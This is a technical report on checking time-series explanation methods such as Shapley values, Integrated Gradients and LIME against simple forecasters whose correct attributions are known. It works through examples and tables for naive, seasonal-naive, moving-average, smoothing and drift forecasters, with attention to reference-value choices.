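# Testing explanation methods on naive forecasters whose logic is known

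## Forecasters, explanations and the missing answer key

Time series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values, such as a shop's sales or a city's electricity demand, from its past values. Many modern forecasting models are too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers have built explanation methods that estimate how much each past value contributed to a forecast. These methods can be wrong, and a complicated model usually has no independently known correct explanation to check them against. One remedy is to test them on a forecasting rule so simple that anyone can work out the correct explanation in advance. The simplest such rule is the naive forecaster, which repeats the last observed value.

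### Simple forecasters

A time series is a list of observations in time order, such as one per month or quarter. In this report, a forecaster is the rule or model that turns past observations into a forecast, not the person running it. The horizon is how many steps ahead the forecast looks. A lag is a past value identified by how many steps back it lies, so lag 1 is the most recent observation and lag 2 is the one before it.

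Suppose a brewery's sales over the past eight quarters, in thousands of barrels, were 43, 52, 61, 47, 44, 55, 66 and 50. The naive forecaster predicts 50 for every future quarter. Software documentation such as *Naive Forecasting Methods* also calls this method "persistence". Beer sales are seasonal, and the seasonal-naive forecaster accounts for this by repeating the most recent value from the same quarter. The next quarter is a first quarter, so it predicts 44, the latest first-quarter figure.

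The moving-average forecaster takes the mean of the last k observations. With k = 3 it predicts 57. Statisticians also use "moving average" for the MA(q) process, a different model based on past errors that isn't used here. Simple exponential smoothing averages the whole history, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step back. A smoothing weight of 0.5 puts half the weight on the last observation, a quarter on the one before and an eighth on the one before that. A smoothing weight of 1 puts all the weight on the last observation, making the method identical to the naive forecaster. The drift forecaster extends the straight line from the first observation to the last. The brewery's sales rose from 43 to 50 in seven steps, so the line rises by 1 each quarter.

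| Forecaster | 1 quarter ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Seasonal-naive | 44 | 55 | 66 | 50 |
| Moving-average, k = 3 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, weight 0.5, starting from the first observation | 54.3 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Drift | 51 | 52 | 53 | 54 |

These rules take very little code. The Python library sktime, for example, offers drift, windowed-mean and seasonal forecasts through a single class called NaiveForecaster.

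### How explainers produce an attribution

An explainer is a method or software tool that explains a model's output. The explainers discussed here produce an attribution, which assigns each input a number for how much it counted toward one particular output. When the model is a forecaster, the inputs are usually lags.

"Counted" can refer to sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how much the forecast changes per unit change in an input. Contribution is how much an input moved the forecast away from the forecast at the reference values. An input's reference value is the number that replaces it when the explainer treats it as absent. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that the need for a reference comes from how people ordinarily assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

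Several popular explainers estimate Shapley values, which come from game theory and split a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts with every lag at its reference value, switches the lags to their actual values one at a time, and records the change in the forecast at each switch. Because the order can affect these changes, the process is repeated for every possible order. A lag's Shapley value is the average of its changes across all orders, and the values for all the lags add up to the difference between the actual forecast and the forecast at the reference values. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of inputs, and 24 monthly lags have almost 17 million subsets. Shapley sampling reduces the computation by using a random sample of orders.

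*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, a method that needs less computation. It switches random subsets of inputs on and off, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear regression with one on-off variable per input. The weight of each subset depends on its size. With eight inputs, a subset with one input switched on counts 20 times as much as a subset with four. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the regression coefficients exactly equal the Shapley values if the regression covers every subset. In practice it covers only a sample of them, so the result is an estimate.

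TreeSHAP is exact and fast, but it works only on tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) describe an algorithm that works down each tree and tracks what proportion of all subsets would end up in each leaf, so it doesn't have to try subsets one by one. They report a time of 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs.

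Neural networks allow another approach, because software can compute their gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each input at the current values. A method called gradient times input multiplies each sensitivity by the input's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) says this product approximates how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The method therefore uses zero as its reference value, even if zero makes no sense for the data.

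A gradient at a single point can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives no credit to the function's only input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference values to the actual values, then multiplies each input's average by the difference between its actual and reference values. In the example, with a reference value of 0, that is 0.5 times 2, or 1, which is the full change in the output. The averaging usually takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

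LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), treats any model as a black box. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a small linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the explanation. Somebody has to choose how to alter the input, how quickly the weight falls with distance, and how many inputs the linear model may use. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's standard choices are heuristic and do not reproduce Shapley values.

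Another approach is to explain a second model that imitates the original. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) runs a forecaster repeatedly over a series' history, each time giving it a longer stretch of the past, and collects the forecasts. It then trains a tree ensemble, called the surrogate, to predict those forecasts rather than the series itself, using readable inputs such as lags, rolling averages and calendar dates. TreeSHAP can explain the surrogate quickly. The approach suits almost any forecaster because it needs no access to the forecaster's internals. However, the attribution describes the original only to the extent that the surrogate copies it.

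### Why nobody can mark the answer

Suppose we apply one of these explainers to a neural network that forecasts next month's sales, and it gives most of the credit to lag 13. The network may really depend on lag 13, which would be odd, since lag 12 is the same month a year earlier. Or it may depend on lag 12, and the explainer's output is off by one position. The network's weights determine which is true, but there are millions of them and nobody can read the answer from them.

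*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications on evaluating explanations and describes the same difficulty. A strange explanation may come from a faulty explainer or a flawed model, and a person cannot confidently tell which. A sensible-looking explanation is not much more trustworthy, because a flawed model and a faulty explainer can together produce one.

Researchers have tried to get round this by altering the inputs that an explainer ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered inputs may resemble nothing in the training data, and that the output may fall for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical test that separated this effect from a fault in the model or the explainer, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any good explainer ought to have. One axiom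 is that an input gets zero credit if the function does not depend on it. Axioms are useful for ruling methods out, but they do not establish whether lag 13 deserved its credit, or whether a particular piece of software computes what its designers intended.

Models with few inputs are a partial exception, because a computer can run through every subset of the inputs and produce exact Shapley values. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* for models with seven inputs, which have only 128 subsets. Comparing an estimate with the exact values exposes its sampling error. But exact calculation is impractical for the long input windows common in forecasting, and if the code that fills in absent inputs is wrong, the exact values will be wrong too.

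The lack of an answer key would matter less if explainers agreed. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction. Disagreements had come up for 21 of them, meaning different top inputs, a different order among those inputs, or opposite signs. Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers, including LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, on tabular, text and image data. For a neural network that assigned risk scores to criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning that the two explainers ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Some pairs agreed much more closely, such as LIME and KernelSHAP on images, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. None of the data were time series, so the figures do not carry over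 directly to forecasting, but people use largely the same explainers on forecasters.

The same researchers asked a second group how they settle such conflicts, and 14 people had encountered them in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matches the model. The paper's main figure, that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary heuristics or no idea what to do, is therefore based on only 12 people. That is a small number to report as a percentage, though the result fits the interviews. When the survey showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of their choices were based on which one better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide if the explanation is meant to show whether the model does something unintuitive.

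Disagreement between explanation methods does not prove that either is wrong. Suppose a forecaster predicts the smaller of the last two values, which are 1 and 3, and both reference values are zero. The forecast is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because that input is the smaller one all along the straight line from the reference values to the actual values. Shapley values split the credit equally, because the forecast stays at zero until both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this function as an example, call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

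Changing the reference value can have the same effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With both reference values at zero, the inputs share the credit equally. If the first input's reference value is 1 instead, that input no longer differs from its reference, and the second input gets all the credit. Each answer is correct for its own comparison. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that in neural networks, too, an input that is relevant under one reference value can become irrelevant under another.

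An attribution is therefore right or wrong only relative to a stated convention. Ground truth, the attribution known to be right, requires both that convention and the model's actual logic. People can agree on a convention for any forecaster, but they can see the logic plainly only when the forecaster is simple.

### Benchmark and test case

Analysts know the naive forecaster mainly as a benchmark of accuracy. A complex model that cannot beat the last observed value is hard to justify, and the tutorial *Simple forecasting techniques* says analysts should consider a complex model only if it beats a simple benchmark. The textbook chapter *3.1 Some simple forecasting methods* warns that one of the simple methods will sometimes be the best available.

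One common measure of accuracy has the comparison built in. The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, goes back to a 2006 article by Hyndman and Koehler, according to OTexts' *3.8 Further reading*. It is a ratio:

MASE = (mean absolute error of the forecasts) ÷ (mean absolute error of one-step naive forecasts over the training data)

Over the brewery's eight quarters, the naive forecaster misses by 9, 9, 14, 3, 11, 11 and 16, an average of about 10.4. A model whose later forecasts miss by 5.2 on average has a MASE of 5.2/10.4, or 0.5. A MASE below 1 means the model's errors are smaller on average than the naive forecaster's one-step errors. For seasonal data, analysts often divide by the seasonal-naive forecaster's average error instead.

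A naive forecaster can also be used to test explainers, even if it forecasts badly, because it is a transparent model: its formula is known and simple enough to read the correct attribution from. Lundberg and Lee remark that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", so there is usually no point in running an explainer on a naive forecaster. It is useful for testing the explainer, however, because the correct answer is known before the explainer runs. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to neural networks that they build by hand to follow known logic. They liken their tests to unit tests in software engineering, which check one small piece of behaviour at a time.

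The check replaces the complex model with a naive forecaster, keeps the data, the list of inputs and the explainer's settings unchanged, and compares the explainer's output with the attribution that follows from the forecaster's rule. On the brewery series, with a reference value of 40 for every lag, the forecast is 50 and the forecast at the reference values is 40, so lag 1 should receive a contribution of +10 and the other seven lags zero.

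Suppose the explainer returns +7 for lag 1 and +3 for lag 4. The naive forecaster never uses lag 4, so the +3 must be an error in the explainer or its setup. The total is still right, and the credit for lag 4 looks sensible because lag 4 is the same season one year earlier.

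## Working out the correct attribution for each simple forecaster

The correct attribution for the naive forecaster on the brewery series is easy to work out, because only one input can receive any credit. Forecasters that combine several past values take some arithmetic, but one short formula covers all of them. The examples from here on use the series 98, 104, 101, 107, 110 and 120, ordered from oldest to newest, so lag 1 is 120 and lag 6 is 98. The reference value is 100 for every lag.

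### Three questions with different answers

An attribution can show which inputs the forecaster uses, how sensitive the forecast is to each one, or how much each one contributed to a particular forecast.

The moving-average forecaster with k = 3 uses only lags 1, 2 and 3, and it forecasts 112.33. All three lags have the same sensitivity, one third, because adding 3 to any of them adds 1 to the forecast. But their contributions differ. The last observation is 20 above its reference value and adds 6.67 to the forecast, while 110 adds 3.33 and 107 adds 2.33. An explainer that measures sensitivity could draw three equal bars, and one that measures contributions could draw bars of 6.67, 3.33 and 2.33. Both would be right, so if we marked the first against the second's answer, we would wrongly report a fault.

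A forecaster uses an input if changing that input alone can ever change the forecast. An unused input has zero sensitivity and zero contribution, but a used input also has zero contribution when its value equals its reference value. If the last observation had been 100, the reference value, the naive forecaster's correct contributions would all be zero, even though the forecast depends entirely on lag 1. On the example series, the seasonal-naive forecaster with a period of 4 forecasts 101 for the next step, so the only input it uses has a contribution of just 1.

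Sensitivity and contribution can even rank inputs in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the sensitivities, which favour the second investment by almost ten to one. But suppose the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. With reference values of zero, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper prints the second figure as $1,000, but its own total of $115,000 requires $10,000.)

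The literature uses the terms "local" and "global" attribution inconsistently. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives two attributions for a linear model, and it calls the coefficients "global" and the coefficients times the inputs "local". Anyone checking an explainer should therefore look at its formula and not rely on the label.

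Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how much the choice of question matters. They trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. From the equations they computed a separate benchmark attribution for each of three families of explainers: those that report sensitivity, those like gradient times input that have a built-in reference, and those like Integrated Gradients that let the user choose the reference. Each explainer's output resembled the benchmark for its own family. Correlations between the sensitivity and gradient-times-input families were close to zero, from −0.08 to 0.02, when the researchers kept the signs of the numbers.

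Their reference answers describe the physical system, which the network only approximates, so a mismatch could come from the network or the explainer. A naive forecaster's formula is the whole model, so reference answers derived from it describe the model itself.

Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, object to contributions for a different reason. Their example model subtracts the second input from the first. With inputs of 1 and −1 and reference values of zero, the output is 2. The sensitivities are 1 and −1, but Integrated Gradients gives each input a contribution of 1. A reader might take those equal contributions as advice to raise both inputs equally, which would leave the output unchanged.

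Hui and colleagues prefer an attribution that picks out one pattern across all the inputs, which should reproduce the forecast when added to the reference values. For the three-value moving average, the pattern raises each of the last three values by 12.33, giving all three equal credit. This convention makes sense for researchers who want to steer a climate model, as Hui and colleagues do. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients follow a different convention and give each input its own share, so a test should not penalize such methods for following their own definition.

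### The formula for a weighted sum

All the simple forecasters in the earlier table are weighted sums of past values:

forecast = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the value at lag 1, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant, which is zero for these forecasters. The sensitivity of lag i is simply its weight wᵢ. If rᵢ is its reference value, then:

contribution of lag i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) prove in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* that this is the Shapley value for an autoregressive model, which forecasts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last W values. The naive forecaster is the special case where the constant is 0, the weight on lag 1 is 1, and all other weights are 0.

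The proof starts with any set of lags at their actual values and the others, including lag i, at their reference values. Switching lag i to its actual value changes only one term in the sum, from wᵢrᵢ to wᵢxᵢ, so the forecast changes by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) regardless of which other lags were already switched. The Shapley value of lag i is a weighted average of these changes over all possible sets, with weights that add up to 1, so it also equals wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

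The table below shows the calculation for lag 1 of the moving-average forecaster. It leaves out lags 4 to 6, which have no effect. The averaging weight is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the listed lags come before lag 1.

| Lags already switched on | Forecast before | Forecast after adding lag 1 | Change | Averaging weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 106.67 | 6.67 | 1/3 |
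| Lag 2 | 103.33 | 110.00 | 6.67 | 1/6 |
| Lag 3 | 102.33 | 109.00 | 6.67 | 1/6 |
| Lags 2 and 3 | 105.67 | 112.33 | 6.67 | 1/3 |

Shapley sampling normally needs many random orders because the changes vary from one order to the next. For a weighted sum, the changes are the same in every order, so a single order gives the exact contributions as long as each lag has one fixed reference value. If Shapley sampling still returns the wrong contributions, the cause can't be too few samples.

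Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for linear models, with each input's average as its reference value. However, their version has an error that would affect any test that copied it: they give the starting point, to which the contributions are added, as the constant b. For the naive forecaster b is zero, so with a reference value of 100 and a contribution of 20, their formula gives a total of 20, when the forecast is 120. The correct starting point is the forecast at the reference values, which is 100. This also follows from their own requirement that an explanation add up to the model's output.

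The formula also assumes that the explainer fills in each absent lag without using the values of the lags that are present. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the formula for independent inputs and gives a different calculation for dependent ones. Neighbouring values in a time series are rarely independent, so the way an explainer fills in absent lags can change the correct attribution.

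Integrated Gradients gives the same result, and the derivation is shorter. In a weighted sum, the gradient for lag i is wᵢ at every point on the line from the reference values to the actual values, so the average gradient is also wᵢ. Multiplying this average by xᵢ − rᵢ gives the formula above.

Ancona and colleagues proved that five methods give identical attributions when the model is linear: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, two methods that pass credit backwards through a neural network's layers, and occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero and records the change in the output. They also proved that, for a linear model, the attributions of any group of inputs add up to the change in the output when the whole group is removed. We can check this on the moving average, using 100 instead of zero for a removed input. Setting lags 1 and 2 to 100 lowers the forecast by 10,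 from 112.33 to 102.33, which equals the sum of their contributions, 6.67 and 3.33.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values must agree on a weighted sum if they use the same reference values, whereas they can legitimately disagree on a forecaster that predicts the smaller of two values, as the earlier example showed. If two contribution methods disagree on a naive forecaster of this kind, at least one is faulty or they are using different references.

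### One step ahead on the example series

The naive forecaster has a weight of 1 on lag 1 and 0 on every other lag, so lag 1 contributes 20 and the others contribute 0. The seasonal-naive forecaster has a weight of 1 on lag 4, which contributes 1. The moving average has weights of one third on lags 1 to 3, so they contribute 6.67, 3.33 and 2.33, as already described.

Villani and colleagues have a separate proposition about moving averages that is easy to use by mistake. It concerns the MA(q) process, which forecasts from past shocks. A shock is the gap between an observation and the model's prediction for it. The proof replaces each past shock with the difference between two neighbouring observations, but the two are equal only if the model predicted that each observation would equal the one before it.

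Applying the proof's algebra to the three-value moving average, with a coefficient of one third for each term, would give badly wrong weights. Lag 1 would keep its weight of one third, but lags 2 and 3 would drop to zero, and lag 4, which the forecaster never uses, would get a weight of minus one third.

The substitution is doubtful even for the MA(q) process. In the simplest case, with one past shock and a coefficient of 0.5, we can rewrite the shock in terms of observations by repeatedly substituting the model's equation. The resulting weights are 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on, back through the whole history. The paper's substitution gives only two weights, 0.5 and −0.5. Its formulas for larger models with a moving-average part rely on the same step, so only the autoregressive proposition is safe to use as an answer key.

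Simple exponential smoothing needs a little more care because a finite series has to begin from some initial level, which also receives weight. *Exponential Smoothing* gives the full set of weights. With a smoothing weight of α and n observations, lag 1 has weight α, lag 2 has α(1 − α), lag 3 has α(1 − α)², and so on, and the starting level has the remaining (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.5 and six observations, the lags have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.0313 and 0.0156, and the starting level has the remaining 0.0156. If the starting level is the first observation, as in the earlier brewery example, lag 6 receives both weights of 0.0156. The forecast is 113.5, and lag 1 contributes 10 of the 13.5 above the reference.

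With a smaller smoothing weight, the correct attribution is less intuitive. When α = 0.2, the last observation has a weight of 0.2, while the starting level has a weight of 0.8⁶, or 0.26. Adding the first observation's own weight of 0.07 gives lag 6 a total of 0.33, the largest of any lag. An explainer that reported the greatest sensitivity for the oldest value would be correct, even though it would look broken.

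If the starting level instead does not depend on the inputs, lag 6 has a weight of only 0.07 and the leftover weight goes to the constant b. Forecasting software may estimate α and the starting level from the series. The formula then applies only if those estimates stay fixed while the explainer alters the inputs, because refitting would change the weights.

The drift forecaster shows why it is worth simplifying a formula before reading the answer from it. *The forecasters’ toolbox*, a set of university lecture slides, defines the forecast as the last value plus the average change multiplied by the horizon. That definition appears to use every observation. The five changes in the example series are 6, −3, 6, 3 and 10, and they add up to 22. But each middle observation enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel. Only the first and last observations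 remain:

forecast = last value + horizon × (last value − first value) ÷ (number of observations − 1)

One step ahead, the last value has a weight of 1.2 and the first has a weight of −0.2. The middle lags should get zero even if the code adds up all the changes one by one. Sundararajan and colleagues state the general principle as an axiom called implementation invariance: two models that always give the same outputs should get the same attributions, even if their code differs.

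The drift forecast is 124.4. The last value contributes 1.2 × 20, or 24, and the first contributes −0.2 × (98 − 100), or +0.4. The forecast's sensitivity to the first value is negative because a higher starting point would flatten the line. The contribution is still positive because the series started slightly below the reference value, which made the line slightly steeper and raised the forecast.

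Gradient times input, which uses a reference of zero, would give 144 for the last value and −19.6 for the first. These also add up to 124.4. So even the sign of the first value's contribution depends on the reference.

The full set of correct contributions, one step ahead, is:

| Forecaster | Lag 6 (98) | Lag 5 (104) | Lag 4 (101) | Lag 3 (107) | Lag 2 (110) | Lag 1 (120) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
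| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Seasonal-naive, period 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 101 |
| Moving-average, k = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 112.33 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, weight 0.5, starting from the first observation | −0.063 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.875 | 2.5 | 10 | 113.5 |
| Drift | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 124.4 |

The weights in every row add up to 1, so the forecast at the reference values is 100 and the contributions add up to the forecast minus 100. A correct explanation must match that total, but as the brewery example showed, an explainer can match it while attributing the forecast to the wrong lag.

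### Answers for longer horizons

Many forecasters predict several steps at once, and each step has its own correct attribution. A convenient way to set these out is a lag-by-horizon table, with one row per lag and one column per step ahead. The naive forecaster repeats the same value at every horizon, so its columns are identical:

| Naive | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead | 5 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
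| Lag 1 (120) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lag 2 (110) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 3 (107) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 4 (101) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 5 (104) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 6 (98) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a period of 4, the seasonal-naive forecaster predicts 101, 107, 110 and 120, then returns to 101. The credit moves with it:

| Seasonal-naive | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead | 5 ahead |
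|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 1 (120) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Lag 2 (110) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 3 (107) | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 4 (101) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lag 5 (104) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lag 6 (98) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sensitivities follow the same pattern, with a 1 in place of each nonzero entry. They show the forecaster's logic more clearly, because the contributions of 1 in the lag 4 row are easy to miss beside the 20.

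The tables count lags back from the last observation, but some software counts them back from the date being forecast. By the second method, the seasonal-naive forecaster uses the value four steps back at horizons 1 to 4 and eight steps back at horizons 5 to 8. Both descriptions are correct, but a test that mixes them will report errors at every horizon except the first, where the two counts are the same.

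Combining horizons can also hide a forecaster's logic. Raykar and colleagues offer "semi-local" explanations, which give one attribution for a whole stretch of the forecast. If we average the seasonal-naive contributions over the first four horizons, lags 1 to 4 get 5, 2.5, 1.75 and 0.25, exactly the same as for a moving-average forecaster with k = 4. An explainer could therefore pass a check on those averages without detecting that the forecaster is seasonal.

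With each further step ahead, the drift forecaster's weight on the last value rises by 0.2 and its weight on the first value falls by 0.2. Five steps ahead, the last value has a weight of 2 and contributes 40, while the first has a weight of −1 and contributes 2. Simple exponential smoothing, like the naive forecaster, has the same attributions at every step ahead, so its columns are identical.

The moving average also has the same correct contributions at every horizon if it follows the definition in *inventory analytics*, which uses the mean of the last few observations as the forecast for all future periods. Some programs instead feed each forecast back in as an observation. Two steps ahead, such a program would average 112.33, 120 and 110 and predict 114.11. The correct contributions of lags 1 to 3 would then be 8.89, 4.44 and 0.78. The two versions agree one step ahead, so it is worth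 comparing their later forecasts before using either set of contributions. The naive forecaster gives the same forecasts either way, because it only repeats the last value.

Published explanations of forecasters use the same layout, usually drawn as a heatmap. *NVExplain* (2026) compares two heatmaps for a weather dataset. The one from the explainer TimeSHAP scatters credit across many lags, while the one from the paper's own method concentrates it on recent lags and fades smoothly as the horizon grows. *NVExplain* presents the smoother map as easier to interpret, and it probably is, but smoothness is not evidence of accuracy. In the correct map for a seasonal-naive forecaster, the credit jumps from lag 1 at horizon 4 to lag 4 at horizon 5, so an explainer that smoothed out the jump would be wrong.

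### Plots, counterfactuals and explanations of error

Some explainers produce a plot or a suggested change instead of a list of numbers, and we can work out the correct output for these too when the forecaster is simple. A partial-dependence plot shows how the forecast changes as one input varies. Raykar and colleagues use it both for a single forecast and for the average forecast across a dataset.

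For the naive forecaster, the plot for lag 1 should be a straight line with a slope of 1. An input of 90 gives a forecast of 90, and an input of 120 gives 120. The plots for all other lags should be flat, at 120 for a single forecast on the example series and at the average of the last values in the input windows for a dataset.

The slope in a partial-dependence plot is the input's weight, so the plot shows how sensitive the forecast is to that input. The moving average should produce three lines, each with a slope of one third. The drift forecaster should produce a rising line for the last value and a gently falling one for the first, even though both contributions are positive on the example series.

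A SHAP dependence plot is similar but shows an input's contribution on the vertical axis instead of the forecast. For lag 1 of the naive forecaster, the plot also has a slope of 1, and it crosses zero at the reference value. With a reference value of 100, an input of 90 contributes −10 and an input of 120 contributes 20.

Higgs and colleagues use "counterfactual explanation" to mean the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the prediction. Suppose we ask what would have made the naive forecast 130 instead of 120. The correct counterfactual changes only the last observation, to 130. A counterfactual that also alters lag 4 still produces a forecast of 130, but the change to lag 4 has no effect on it.

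Other forecasters don't always have a single correct counterfactual. To raise the moving average by 3, we could add 9 to one of the last three values or add 3 to each of them. The first option changes the fewest inputs, and the second minimizes the sum of the squared changes, so the answer key has to define the "smallest" change. The naive forecaster has the same correct counterfactual under either definition, which makes it the easier test.

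Some explainers attribute the forecast's error rather than the forecast. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for the negative squared error, so an input gets positive credit if including it makes the forecast more accurate. This calculation requires the actual outcome.

Suppose the next observation is 115. With every lag at its reference value, the naive forecaster would have predicted 100 and missed by 15, for a squared error of 225. With the actual values, it predicted 120 and missed by 5, for a squared error of 25. Lag 1 therefore gets +200. If the next observation is 105 instead, the squared error is 25 with the reference values and 225 with the actual values, so lag 1 gets −200, even though its contribution to the forecast is +20 in both cases.

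For any weighted sum, the expansion in Zhao and colleagues' proof leads to a simple rule. Let e be the outcome minus the forecast at the reference values, and let Q be the total of all the contributions to the forecast. Then:

credit for the error = contribution to the forecast × (2e − Q)

With an outcome of 115, the moving average has e = 15 and Q = 12.33, so we multiply each contribution by 2e − Q = 17.67. Lags 1, 2 and 3 get 117.8, 58.9 and 41.2, which add up to the total reduction in squared error, 217.9. The proportions between the lags are the same as before, but the units differ and the signs may too.

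Squaring the error also makes the order of switching matter. Switching lag 1 first reduces the squared error by 155.6, but switching it last reduces it by only 80. Zhao and colleagues prove that for weighted sums, averaging over any one order and its reverse gives the exact attribution, and here the average is indeed 117.8.

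## Choosing the reference value and how absent inputs are filled in

The correct contributions so far assume that every lag has a reference value of 100 and that the explainer fills in an absent lag with that value, no matter which other lags are present. Different choices can change the correct contributions, so anyone testing an explainer has to settle both choices before running it.

### What the reference value changes

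According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), the reference is often zero or the mean of the data. Some explainers instead compare the input with a background sample, a set of other inputs, usually from the training data. In forecasting, the last observation is another natural choice. The table below applies the weighted-sum formula to the example series (98, 104, 101, 107, 110, 120), using the same reference value for every lag.

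| Reference value | Naive: lag 1 | Seasonal-naive, period 4: lag 4 | Moving-average, k = 3: lags 1, 2, 3 | Drift: lags 1, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 101 | 40, 36.67, 35.67 | 144, −19.6 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | 6.67, 3.33, 2.33 | 24, 0.4 |
| 106.67 (series mean) | 13.33 | −5.67 | 4.44, 1.11, 0.11 | 16, 1.73 |
| 120 (last observation) | 0 | −19 | 0, −3.33, −4.33 | 0, 4.4 |

Every entry is correct. The rows differ because each one measures the forecast against a different reference value. The seasonal-naive forecast of 101 is far above zero but below the series mean, so lag 4's contribution is positive when the reference is zero and negative when it is the mean, even though the forecaster is the same.

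A reference of zero makes sense for a quantity such as sales, where zero means "none". But most of the credit then reflects the general level of the series. The moving average's contributions of 40, 36.67 and 35.67 are almost equal, so a chart of them would look much like a chart of its sensitivities.

A reference of zero can also be the mean unintentionally, because many forecasting programs first standardize a series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The last observation in the example becomes 1.88 standard deviations, and with a reference of zero, that is also lag 1's contribution. It equals 13.33 in the original units, compared with 120 when the reference is zero in those units.

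A background sample needs a little more care, because its average for a lag can differ from the series mean. Suppose the explainer uses windows of three observations and draws its sample from the three windows before the current one, which end in 101, 107 and 110. The naive forecaster's lag 1 contributes 19, 13 and 10 against these windows, or 14 on average. The table shows 13.33 because it uses the series mean of 106.67, while the windows' last values average 106. The gap grows when a series has a strong trend, since each lag then has a different average across the windows.

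For a weighted sum, averaging over a background sample gives the same result as using the sample's average as the single reference. The two results can differ for other forecasters, such as the one that predicts the smaller of the last two values. If the background sample consists of the windows (0, 4) and (4, 0), each window produces a forecast of 0, but their average, (2, 2), produces a forecast of 2.

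Researchers disagree about which reference is best. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) favours the model's average output because any single reference input can be arbitrary. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) argues that most research has focused on calculating Shapley values and neglected the reference, which is needed to interpret the values correctly. When testing an explainer, recording the reference matters more than which one is chosen, with one exception.

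### When the correct answer is zero everywhere

Every lag of the naive forecaster gets a contribution of zero if the reference value equals the last observation. This is correct because the forecast is 120 with both the actual inputs and the reference values, so there is no difference to explain.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the same point about a model that adds two inputs. They argue that an input equal to its mean contributes nothing to the output's deviation from the mean. An explainer that gave lag 1 a positive contribution when the last observation is the reference would be wrong. But a broken explainer that always returned zeros would pass, so the last observation is a poor reference for testing explainers on the naive forecaster.

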